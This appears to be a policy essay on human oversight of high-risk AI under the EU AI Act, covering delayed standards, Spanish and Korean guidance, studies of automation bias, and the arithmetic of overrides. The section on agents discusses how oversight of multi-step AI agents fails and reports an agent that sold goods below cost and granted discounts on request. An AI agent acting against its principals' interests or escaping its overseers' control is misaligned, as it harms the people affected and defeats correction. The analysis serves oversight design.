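### The missing standard and the new timetable

EU product law usually leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a high-risk system conforms to a standard whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard on oversight to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that providers and deployers would have to keep up with the evidence. They acknowledge that this research is unsettled and that testing every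 oversight arrangement for bias would be expensive. A checklist verified by psychologists might be cheaper.

The harmonised standards under the Act are behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in preparation.

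Human oversight has also moved to its own draft, prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). It was originally part of prEN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency, and the Spanish guide still refers to it under that number. The version of prEN 18229-1 that went out for comment in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has the subtitle "Logging". Germany's standards body, DIN, published prEN 18229-3 on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. Following the human oversight standard creates no presumption of compliance until the final version appears in the Official Journal.

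According to DIN, the draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, and is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore help the vendor much more than the agency, although the agency controls the workload. The public has had limited influence on the text. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the responsible committee's members come largely from industry, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy of the draft. In November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request for more openness about how the standards are developed.

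The delay is one reason why legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Under the original Act, most listed uses would have had to comply from 2 August 2026, and AI in regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, and allowed more time for systems already in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows that the amendment did not change the wording of the oversight duty. Companies therefore have more time to prepare for the same requirements, and claimants must wait longer for them to apply.

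### A Spanish guide and a Korean statute

AESIA's guide, last revised in December 2025, offers practical, non-binding advice while the standard is missing. The agency developed it with participants in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies work with regulators on how to comply.

To address automation bias, AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode. The vendor builds a function that deliberately produces wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to test overseers before the system goes live and to train them afterwards. In one of AESIA's examples, similar to that of the benefits agency, a system for granting family aid proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official must notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. AESIA confines the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in a live system could lead to a real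 one.

Planted errors let an inspector measure awareness. If a caseworker accepts eight out of ten, the agency can hardly claim that its oversight is effective. A good result proves less, since people who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than usual.

AESIA is also stricter than Article 14 about when people should step in. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person validate each action, even if there are many. It advises against relying on someone who can only reverse automated actions later, because the effects of those actions on fundamental rights may be hard to undo. In the family aid example, an official validates every amount. The system records its proposal and the official's decision, so an auditor could see how often they differ. Unless the benefits agency hires more staff, though, its officials will have less time for each claim.

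The guide also recommends that the system explain to families in ordinary language why it turned them down and what would have to change for them to qualify. Article 14 contains no such provision because it concerns the overseer. Such an explanation could help the claimant with the old address more than a better-designed stop button would.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is much less specific than the EU Act, but it has been in force since January 2026, while the EU's oversight duty does not yet apply. Article 34 of the Korean act requires operators of "high-impact" AI to provide for human management and supervision, along with risk management, explanations, user protection and records. High-impact uses include official decisions on eligibility for public services. The statute does not list the abilities a supervisor needs or mention automation bias. The responsible minister may publish detailed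 measures, but can only recommend that operators follow them. An operator that neglects supervision can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but only if it disobeys an order to stop or correct the breach.

### Agents that take many steps

EU legislators wrote the Act before AI agents came into wide use. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act has no separate category for agents. It treats an agent like any other AI system, so Article 14 applies if the agent serves a high-risk purpose.

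Suppose the benefits agency replaces its software with an agent that handles claims from start to finish. Overnight the agent searches public registers, writes to employers, asks claimants for documents, sets deadlines and suspends payments when a deadline passes. In the morning a caseworker reads a summary. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the abilities in Article 14(4) presuppose a form of control that is hard to establish over such a system. Overseers, they argue, would have to understand its behaviour in real time and be able to halt or reverse its actions.

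The agent is difficult to understand and monitor because it works faster than anyone can read and may divide its work among several other agents. The vendor may not fully understand it either. If the agent runs on another company's model, the vendor depends on what that company discloses, and Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's disclosure rules too general for this purpose.

An AI agent's output is hard to interpret because it is spread across many actions. Suppose the agent finds three small discrepancies in a claimant's records and sends three letters in a week, each asking for different documents within five days. Each letter is reasonable, but a claimant who is ill cannot answer all three in time, and the agent suspends the payments. A caseworker who checked only one of the letters would have found nothing wrong. The caseworker is also more exposed to automation bias, because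 nobody can read every step and the agent itself writes the summary they rely on.

Gardhouse and colleagues give a real example of failure by accumulation, though not from a high-risk use. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine business in its office. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money over the month. A newer version with better oversight tools did much better in the same office, but lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. Models have improved a great deal since, but even when the agent is very capable, each small concession can look harmless to the person reviewing it.

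The last two abilities are override and interruption. The caseworker can reject a draft refusal, but cannot undo the disclosure once an employer has read a letter that mentions suspected fraud. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic shutdown works only if somebody has foreseen the events that should trigger it, and a rollback only if there is a safe earlier state to return to. If the caseworker stops the benefits agent, some claimants may already have lost their payments, and the stopped agent cannot restore them.

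Requiring approval for every step would solve some of these problems but leave little point in having an agent. Nannini and colleagues suggest concentrating approval on actions with serious or irreversible effects. The agent could search registers freely but would have to wait for the caseworker before suspending a payment, while continuing with any work that did not depend on the answer. This is sensible for actions that people recognise as dangerous beforehand. It would not have stopped the three letters, because nobody would have listed a request for documents as an action needing approval.

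### Oversight in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose moving much of the overseer's work to before the agent acts. Baum and Laux had already identified this kind of oversight in their taxonomy, and the newer paper sets out what it would require. The overseer writes a "normative agenda", lets the agent work within it, inspects the results and revises the agenda for the next round.

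An agenda contains purposes, authorisation boundaries, considerations and escalation triggers. At the benefits agency, the purposes might be to pay every valid claim promptly and to detect fraud, with prompt payment taking priority in doubtful cases. The authorisation boundaries would specify what the agent may do, for instance that it may consult the population register but not social media. The considerations would guide it where no rule fits, such as the principle that nobody should lose a benefit because of illness. The escalation triggers would determine when it must hand a case to a person, for example after a second request for documents within a month. Oversight in advance therefore complements intervention while the agent is running by specifying when somebody has to intervene.

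Baum and colleagues illustrate the need for this with an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full calendar. But over a week, most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would have objected to this pattern but could not have seen it in any single refusal. If an agenda had mentioned the commitment to students, the agent could have followed it and the professor could have checked the week's refusals against it.

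For this to work, the agenda has to contain reasons, not only fixed rules, people have to be able to compare the agent's conduct with it, and revisions have to change how the agent behaves. Baum and colleagues connect these conditions to the abilities listed in Article 14. Inspecting the agent's conduct helps people understand and monitor it, reasons help them interpret its output, and revisable agendas with escalation triggers help them override or interrupt it. Baum and colleagues do not link any of the conditions to the remaining ability in Article 14, awareness of automation bias. This omission matters because an overseer who reads the agent's justifications for its own choices may come to accept them too readily.

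Baum and colleagues expect deployers to write the agenda, probably as part of their duties under Article 26, while providers would have to build agents that can follow one. But a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider under Article 25. It is not yet clear whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. If it could, the agency would have a reason to write as little as possible.

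Baum and colleagues acknowledge other limits. An agency could produce an impressive agenda and regular inspection reports without changing anything the agent does. Someone also has to keep reading records and revising the agenda, which an employee without time or good tools will not manage for long. The people affected need recognised standing and resources to challenge what the agent did, and an agenda does not provide these.

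A more basic limitation of the proposal for the benefits agency is that Baum and colleagues confine their account to a single person in charge of one or more agents, and draw the reasons in the agenda from that person's roles. They do not yet extend it to institutional principals. It is therefore still unclear whose reasons the agency's system should track, since the director, the finance department and the caseworkers would disagree about how much hardship to accept to catch fraud.

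Baum and colleagues also doubt that current agents meet their conditions in any demanding sense. They conclude that organisations should wait to deploy high-risk agents if effective oversight requires oversight in advance and the agents cannot yet support it. Article 14(1) supports the same conclusion, since an agent that nobody can effectively oversee does not comply with it, however well the agent performs.

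## How well human overseers perform

The oversight duties in the AI Act assume that a competent person with proper support can notice a system's mistakes and correct them. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption for decades. In most studies, people catch some of a machine's errors, miss many others and add some of their own. Whether they improve the result depends on the task, the machine and how the work is divided between person and machine.

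### The ironies of automation

Fitts and his colleagues doubted in 1951 that people could stay alert while monitoring machines. In a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that organisations usually automate a task because a machine does at least part of it better than people, and then ask the same people to check the machine. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites Bainbridge's view that this gives the overseer "an impossible task", and adds that evaluating a machine's prediction is harder than making one's own. Automation can also make the rest of a job harder while people's skills decline.

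Later researchers distinguished two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, for example when a caseworker overlooks an obviously false claim that the software did not flag. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example when a caseworker refuses a claim on the software's advice although the file contains proof of the claimant's new address. Green reports that experts make these errors too, and that the bias persists after training and instructions to verify the machine's output. Article 14 requires vendors to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness evidently does not eliminate it.

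Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of algorithms in government, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court cases on controversial risk assessment tools in the United States. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these demands with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches requires.

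The objection to restrictions on solely automated decisions is that a token human can defeat them. Discretion does more, because it gives officials the power to override a recommendation, but Green found that they typically use this power badly. Documents that called for meaningful involvement also wanted overseers to understand the algorithm and consider all relevant information. In some of the studies Green cites, however, explanations increased people's trust in recommendations that were wrong. Others found that people gave more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasised, without realising it. (Green therefore proposed to regulate the institutions that adopt algorithms instead of relying on individual overseers.)

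Some of the evidence was positive. An evaluation of the child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff were able to override many of its errors. Much of the research available in 2022 concerned older tools such as criminal risk scores, but experiments since then have tested language models and larger groups of professionals.

### Caseworkers with a fallible chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent experiment closest to the benefits agency. The participants were 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food benefits. Each was given 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot with every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's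 accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly without a chatbot. Their score rose to 57% with a poor chatbot (53–73% accurate), 73% with a better one (80–93%), and 76% with an excellent one (96–100%). The chatbot clearly helped caseworkers, since even the poor version raised their average score.

The results are much less encouraging as a test of oversight. Caseworkers with near-perfect chatbot advice still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so they often rejected correct suggestions. They also accepted many incorrect ones. On the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without advice and under 20% with the wrong suggestion. On the easiest of these questions, it fell from 75% to about 30%.

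The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or almost none. Caseworkers reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and their agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that agreement depended mainly on how inclined a person was to agree in general, not on an ability to recognise correct suggestions.

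*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The caseworkers did both, which is a problem for any remedy aimed only at automation bias. A warning that made them more suspicious of the chatbot might have led them to reject more of its correct suggestions as well as more of its wrong ones.

The experiment probably understates what caseworkers can do in an office. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use search engines or other tools, and the questions covered unusual situations. The participants also advise applicants, while the officials who decide claims have more training in the rules. Thirty-seven percent of participants failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main analysis because real caseworkers are distracted too.

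### Discriminatory recommendations

Legislators expect overseers to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Bias is harder for overseers to catch than inaccuracy, because each of a biased system's recommendations may look reasonable by itself.

For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen job applicants, and analysed 1,526 of their decisions. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers matched the other four for quality, so a consistent preference for one group would indicate bias.

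Without advice, participants chose more White than non-White candidates for high-status jobs about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-White candidates. When the AI had a more moderate bias, modelled on that of real language models, participants' choices matched it almost exactly. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who considered them poor or unimportant.

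The study's design made the AI unusually influential. The four candidates were equally good, so participants had no strong reason to reject its advice, and each participant saw the most extreme bias only once, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. But many real overseers are in the same position. If the benefits software is slightly harsher on people with foreign names, an overseer can't tell from any single file.

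Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before they screened the candidates instead of afterwards. The test measures unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. Taking it first appeared to increase participants' selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by about 13%. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was significant, so the remedy needs further research before it can be considered a safeguard.

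Experts seem to resist bad advice from AI only somewhat better than non-experts. In an experiment reported in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants from an online panel were wrong in 75.5% of cases when an AI gave them a wrong answer without further explanation. Experienced tutors assessing the same material were wrong in 66%. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were incorrect, the radiologists' accuracy declined significantly, whatever their level of experience.

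*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined discrimination in decisions by 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

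About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They followed neither closely, choosing the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time even when the recommendation was clear. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

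The discriminatory system still affected the outcome. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. People can thus reject much of an AI's advice and still be influenced by its bias. The professionals' own preferences for certain applicants influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so the fair AI did not remove their prejudices.

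In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) took the study to suggest that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

It is hard to say why Wilson's participants followed the AI so closely and Gaudeul's did not. Gaudeul's European participants were professionals, had money at stake, and had received a warning about the discriminatory system. The experiments also differed in the task and the form of the advice. A regulator therefore cannot assume that overseers will usually rely too much on AI, or that they will usually rely on it too little. The safer conclusion from both experiments is that biased recommendations tend to produce more biased decisions, even when a person makes the final choice.

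### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it.

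In 171 of the results, researchers had also tested the AI alone. In those results, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. An earlier analysis by the same researchers (2024), mostly about older kinds of AI, found a shortfall of 0.23. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from that research in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

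The relevant comparison depends on what the benefits agency would otherwise do. If its caseworkers would decide without software, 69% is a large improvement on 55%. If the software would decide alone, adding a caseworker lowers the figure by four percentage points. Article 26(2) of the AI Act concerns a situation more like the second, since it requires an organisation that has chosen to use a high-risk system to assign people to oversee it.

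*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, in the 2024 analysis, people and AI working together usually outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits Bainbridge's irony, because organisations tend to adopt systems that outperform their staff. As AI improves, more overseers will work in settings where adding a person has tended to lower accuracy.

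These averages are limited evidence about oversight. The experiments varied widely, and few of the 2026 results include how the AI performed on its own. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. The benchmark is slightly too demanding because it picks the better of two performers after the results are known, and the winner may have been lucky. Most importantly, average performance on a task may be a poor guide to whether a person would stop a rare disaster. An overseer who makes routine decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if they prevented one catastrophic error a year.

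### Where people improved the result

The most useful field evidence that people can correct a biased system comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can ignore. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They compared the rates at which women and men in the database were selected, with a ratio of 1 meaning equal rates.

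Recruiters consulted the AI's list for 37,070 vacancies. The AI's top candidates for these vacancies had a ratio of 0.710. The ratio was 0.791 among the people recruiters contacted from the list and 0.876 among those they found afterwards through their own searches. For both groups combined, it was 0.854. For the remaining vacancies, recruiters searched only by hand, and the ratio was 0.813.

Recruiters chose when to consult the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed, which weakens the comparison between 0.854 and 0.813. Such differences do not explain the rise from 0.710 to 0.791, because both figures cover the same vacancies. The ratio measures equality but does not measure candidate quality, so a more balanced list could in principle contain less suitable people. Jobindex does not know which candidates employers eventually hired.

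The recruiters had several advantages over the caseworker at the benefits agency. They could search the whole database instead of only accepting or rejecting what the AI proposed. The search results hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, which made some forms of prejudice harder. Recruiters looked at about 106 CVs for each vacancy and contacted 23 people on average. Women made up a larger share of the candidates they contacted than of those they viewed, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny led to fairer choices.

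Other research supports giving people work of their own. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided a task between them. This was one of the few features associated both with improving on people alone and with coming closer to, or exceeding, the performance of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The benefits agency might have the software check income records while the caseworker phones the claimant about missed appointments. The caseworker would then contribute information that the software lacks instead of rechecking its calculations.

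Green mentions another promising technique, asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which gives them their own view to compare with it. This takes longer, so an agency that bought software to save time may be reluctant to do it.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI assistance improved people's performance more when it included explanations, which appears to contradict the studies Green cites. Both findings could be true, because a persuasive explanation makes people follow advice more often, which helps them if the advice is usually good and hurts them when it is wrong. Overseers need explanations that make errors easier to notice, and better average performance does not show that explanations do this.

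### What an override rate can show

Outside the laboratory, regulators and journalists often have only one measure of human oversight, which is how often officials reject an algorithm's recommendations. A very low rejection rate looks like rubber-stamping. Green notes that official guidance has encouraged this interpretation by warning that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

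An override rate alone cannot show how well overseers perform, because the ideal rate depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose benefits software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 claims. A perfect caseworker would override 5% of its recommendations and leave no errors. A caseworker who reversed 50 claims at random would also override 5%, but on average would correct 2.5 mistakes and create 47.5 new ones, leaving 95 errors. If the software made only two mistakes in 1,000 claims, a perfect caseworker would override 0.2%.

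People may also agree with an AI without relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision already matched the AI's advice. Reliance is visible only when the two differ, and if one of them is right, four outcomes are possible.

| Caseworker's first view | Recommendation | What the caseworker does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
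| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first view | The caseworker prevents an error. |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the software | Over-reliance causes an error. |
| Wrong | Right | Follows the software | The software prevents an error. |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first view | Under-reliance causes an error. |

To use this scheme, an agency would have to record caseworkers' first views for a sample of claims and have specialists independently determine the right answers. The sample would need to include claims on which the caseworker and the software agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Few public records contain this information.

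Police in Durham, England, began using an algorithm called HART in 2017 to assess how likely suspects were to reoffend. The EDPS calls it a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed its recommendations. The concern is reasonable, but frequent agreement alone does not show automation bias, because officers may have reached the same conclusions by looking at the same facts.

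Poland's job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, placing 2% in the first, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Some managers discouraged advisers from changing a job seeker's category, and the rules also made changes difficult, according to HIIG, a German research institute. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that people could neither challenge the result nor demand human intervention. Even attentive advisers might rarely override such a system, so a low override rate would be evidence that they lacked authority, not that they were inattentive.

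The Polish record might also not capture some human influence. According to GISWatch, frontline staff conducted the interviews on which the categories depended and entered answers that the system scored from 0 to 8. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. A sympathetic official could have affected the category by choosing a different answer, without formally overriding the result.

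Facial recognition trials in London provide stronger evidence of over-reliance, because researchers could compare officers' judgements with the facts. Green reports that police judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. The officers were responsible for checking the matches and free to reject them, so neither a lack of authority nor the system's accuracy explains why they accepted so many.

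High override rates can be equally misleading. Judges in several parts of the United States have frequently rejected algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial. Green considers most of these overrides harmful because they increased detention and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. People may disagree about how many defendants courts should detain, but the racial difference is hard to defend. At Jobindex, by contrast, recruiters skipped the AI's list for 37% of vacancies and still contacted a fairer mix of people than the AI would have chosen.

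Review times are a similarly weak measure of oversight. In the experiment with the Los Angeles caseworkers, the typical time per question was 37 seconds with a chatbot and 38 seconds without one. Accuracy varied greatly with the quality of the chatbot's advice, but a supervisor who timed the caseworkers would have noticed almost no difference. A very short review time can show that nobody read a long file, but supervisors can't tell from an adequate one whether the file was read well.

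### How review can add errors

Even a fairly careful overseer may create more errors than they correct. Suppose the benefits software again gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and a caseworker who reviews them all corrects 40% of the errors but wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 correct results. The caseworker fixes 20 errors but creates 28.5 new ones on average, so the total rises from 50 to 58.5.

In general, let *e* be the share of claims the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the caseworker corrects, and *w* the share of correct results that the caseworker wrongly overrides. Review removes *c* × *e* errors per claim and adds *w* × (1 − *e*). It reduces the total only if

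*w* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

Here, a caseworker would reduce errors only by wrongly overriding fewer than about 2.1% of the correct results (0.4 × 0.05 / 0.95). Above that limit, overrides would add more errors than they removed. More than half of all overrides therefore have to be right to reduce errors, but only 20 of this caseworker's 48.5 overrides are.

The limit becomes stricter as the software improves. If the software made 20 mistakes in 1,000 claims, the same caseworker would correct eight and introduce 29.4 new ones, more than doubling the total to 41.4. If it made 100 mistakes, the caseworker would correct 40 and introduce 27, reducing the total to 87. At these rates of correction and wrongful override, review reduces errors only if the software gets more than about 7% of claims wrong.

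The agency could make the same caseworker's review more effective by choosing which claims to send. Suppose the software can identify 100 doubtful claims that contain 30 of its 50 errors. The caseworker corrects 12 of those errors and wrongly overrides about two of the 70 claims the software decided correctly.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
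| Caseworker reviews all 1,000 claims | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| The same, with 2.1% wrongful overrides | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Caseworker reviews only 100 doubtful claims | 12 | 2.1 | 40.1 |

Selective review leaves the other 20 errors unchecked. It also depends on the software flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong. If the software makes wrong decisions with high confidence about everyone who has moved house, the caseworker will never see their claims.

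The rates in this example are invented, and real ones could be better or worse. Gosciak and colleagues compared right and wrong chatbot suggestions on 35 questions. Caseworkers answered incorrectly about 27% of the time even when the chatbot was right, compared with the 3% assumed here. Those questions were harder than most benefit claims, and the caseworkers had no file to consult.

The model also counts all errors as equally bad. Suppose the 20 corrections restore benefits to people whom the software wrongly refused, while the 28.5 new errors are payments to people who do not qualify. Review is then worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment (28.5 divided by 20). That condition seems easy to meet if the refused claimant would lose their home. If the caseworker instead tends to refuse valid claims, as the American judges tended to detain people,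 the total of 58.5 errors understates the harm.

It also matters who the errors affect. If a caseworker added 28.5 errors scattered at random and removed 20 that all fell on disabled claimants, the total would rise, but a serious case of discrimination would be gone. Fixed rates also leave out learning and fatigue. The agency could use the caseworker's corrections to fix a fault in the software, preventing errors in later months. A caseworker who rarely sees a mistake may also gradually stop looking.

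Finally, the calculation counts only whether each claim ends with the correct result, and ignores whether anyone listened to the claimant.

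## The argument that human control protects fundamental rights

Experiments on overseers mostly measure whether cases end with the correct result. Defenders of human control usually want more than that. They hold that an agency can wrong a claimant even when it reaches the right answer, for instance by refusing to listen, and that preventing such wrongs takes a person. Their argument has three premises:

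1. Whoever makes a decision that affects people's rights owes them certain things, such as a hearing, attention to their own case and fair treatment.
2. A human decision-maker or overseer can supply these things, and a machine alone cannot.
3. The law puts such a human in place, with power to act.

If so, the rules on human control protect fundamental rights. Strictly speaking, this conclusion also requires that a person who can give a hearing actually does so. A caseworker with full authority and a telephone may never call the claimant.

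The law firmly supports the idea that decision-makers owe people more than accuracy. The EU Charter's article on good administration obliges EU institutions to hear people before taking a measure that would harm them, and to give reasons for their decisions. National law generally places similar duties on bodies such as benefits agencies. Most of the disagreement is about whether fulfilling these duties requires a human, and whether the rules on AI ensure that one is involved.

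### Being heard

Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, locates the human element of legal decisions in the encounter between the decision-maker and the person seeking justice, and in the decision-maker's discretion. The model for the encounter is the day in court. Judges give reasons to show that the encounter took place and that somebody considered the losing side's arguments. But Koulu cites research by the psychologists Lind and Tyler which suggests that people can feel heard without written reasons if they were able to speak their mind.

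Koulu does not think that every decision needs an encounter. Courts and agencies already handle routine cases by standard procedures without one, and the encounter becomes decisive when circumstances are exceptional. A claimant who is 17 and applies for a benefit that starts at 18 has little to discuss. But an agency often cannot tell from a file whether a case is exceptional. For example, the file may show that a claimant missed an appointment, but only the claimant knows that a night in hospital was the reason. Claimants therefore need a way to ask for a hearing, even if few use it.

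It is less clear that the listener has to be human. A language model can now take a claimant's explanation over the phone at any hour, ask sensible follow-up questions and cite the answers when explaining its decision. If being heard means that the claimant's reasons enter into the decision, such a system might do better than a caseworker with 40 calls to make. But no machine can provide a hearing if that requires someone who exercises power over the claimant to face him or her. Defenders of human control need this more demanding idea of a hearing, which not everyone shares.

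### Judging the individual case

Discretion is the freedom to take circumstances into account when applying a rule. According to Koulu, it keeps legal decisions proportionate and prevents gross miscarriages of justice. It also makes arbitrary decisions possible, so the law constrains it with appeals and duties to give reasons. The computer scientist Reuben Binns defends a related ideal, individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones, and he considers human judgement necessary for it. Software trained on past claims cannot meet that standard because it works by generalising from them. More data about a claimant only helps it find closer matches among past claimants.

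People generalise too, and a caseworker who has seen many frauds will expect the next one to look similar. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a test that does not assume people avoid this habit. Before applying a data-driven rule, a decision-maker should take due care to rule out that the person is an exception to it. How much care is due depends on how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is and how much harm a mistake would do. The benefits agency could send a reminder with little checking, because a mistake would do little harm. If the software's result is uncertain and the claimant would lose their home, the agency should find out more before it refuses the claim.

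Koulu observes that automation moves discretion from caseworkers to the people who set the criteria in advance. Keeping a caseworker therefore does not guarantee that the caseworker keeps discretion. At the benefits agency, the criteria are set by the vendor's engineers and a few managers, none of whom meets claimants. Koulu adds that even before computers arrived, officials had to follow internal guidelines in most cases. The loss of discretion is therefore smaller than it looks for routine claims and greatest for unusual ones. Koulu also reports the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's suggestion that the pauses and apparent inefficiencies of court procedure may give decision-makers room to think. If so, an agency that buys software to eliminate delays may also leave its officials less room to think.

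### Participation, and rules people can follow

The philosopher John Danaher argues that for public decisions to be legitimate, the people subject to them must be able to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens both. This objection would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. It is an awkward basis for human oversight, though, because a caseworker can take part in a decision and understand the software without the claimant being able to do either.

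Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, describes lawmakers as normally guiding people by announcing a standard, attaching a penalty and leaving them to decide whether to comply. This treats people as agents who can understand a rule, deliberate about it and control what they do, and it requires rules that they can know in advance and obey. Lucy contrasts this with "technological management", a term from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword for designing products, places or processes so that people cannot do the unwanted thing. For example, a car that cannot exceed the speed limit removes the driver's choice about whether to obey it. Lucy acknowledges the appeal of such a car, which would save lives, but concludes that a general move toward technological management would reduce the amount of human agency in the world.

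The benefits agency could fail its claimants in a related way. People can read and comply with a published rule that requires them to report a new address within 14 days. But if the software has learned to treat a new address as suspicious, it applies an unannounced standard that anyone who moves house will fail. Having a caseworker approve each refusal would not fix this. The agency would have to confine itself to published grounds, and a simple program could apply those as faithfully as a person, perhaps more so. Lucy's argument therefore supports limiting the reasons for which an agency may act, but gives little support to requiring a human to check each decision.

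### Fairness

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, identify three ways human oversight is supposed to make decisions fairer. Overseers can correct bias and error. Unlike machines, they can be held responsible. They can also bring empathy, and with it attention to a person's situation. One of their examples is a teacher who asks why a student keeps failing, learns that the student has a disability or looks after younger siblings, and extends a deadline. Applying fixed standards to everyone would have penalised the student for a disadvantage.

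These aims conflict because people have to compare many cases to notice bias, but empathy depends on closeness to one. A caseworker who is moved by well-written letters will be kinder to people who write well, and so will treat similar claims differently.

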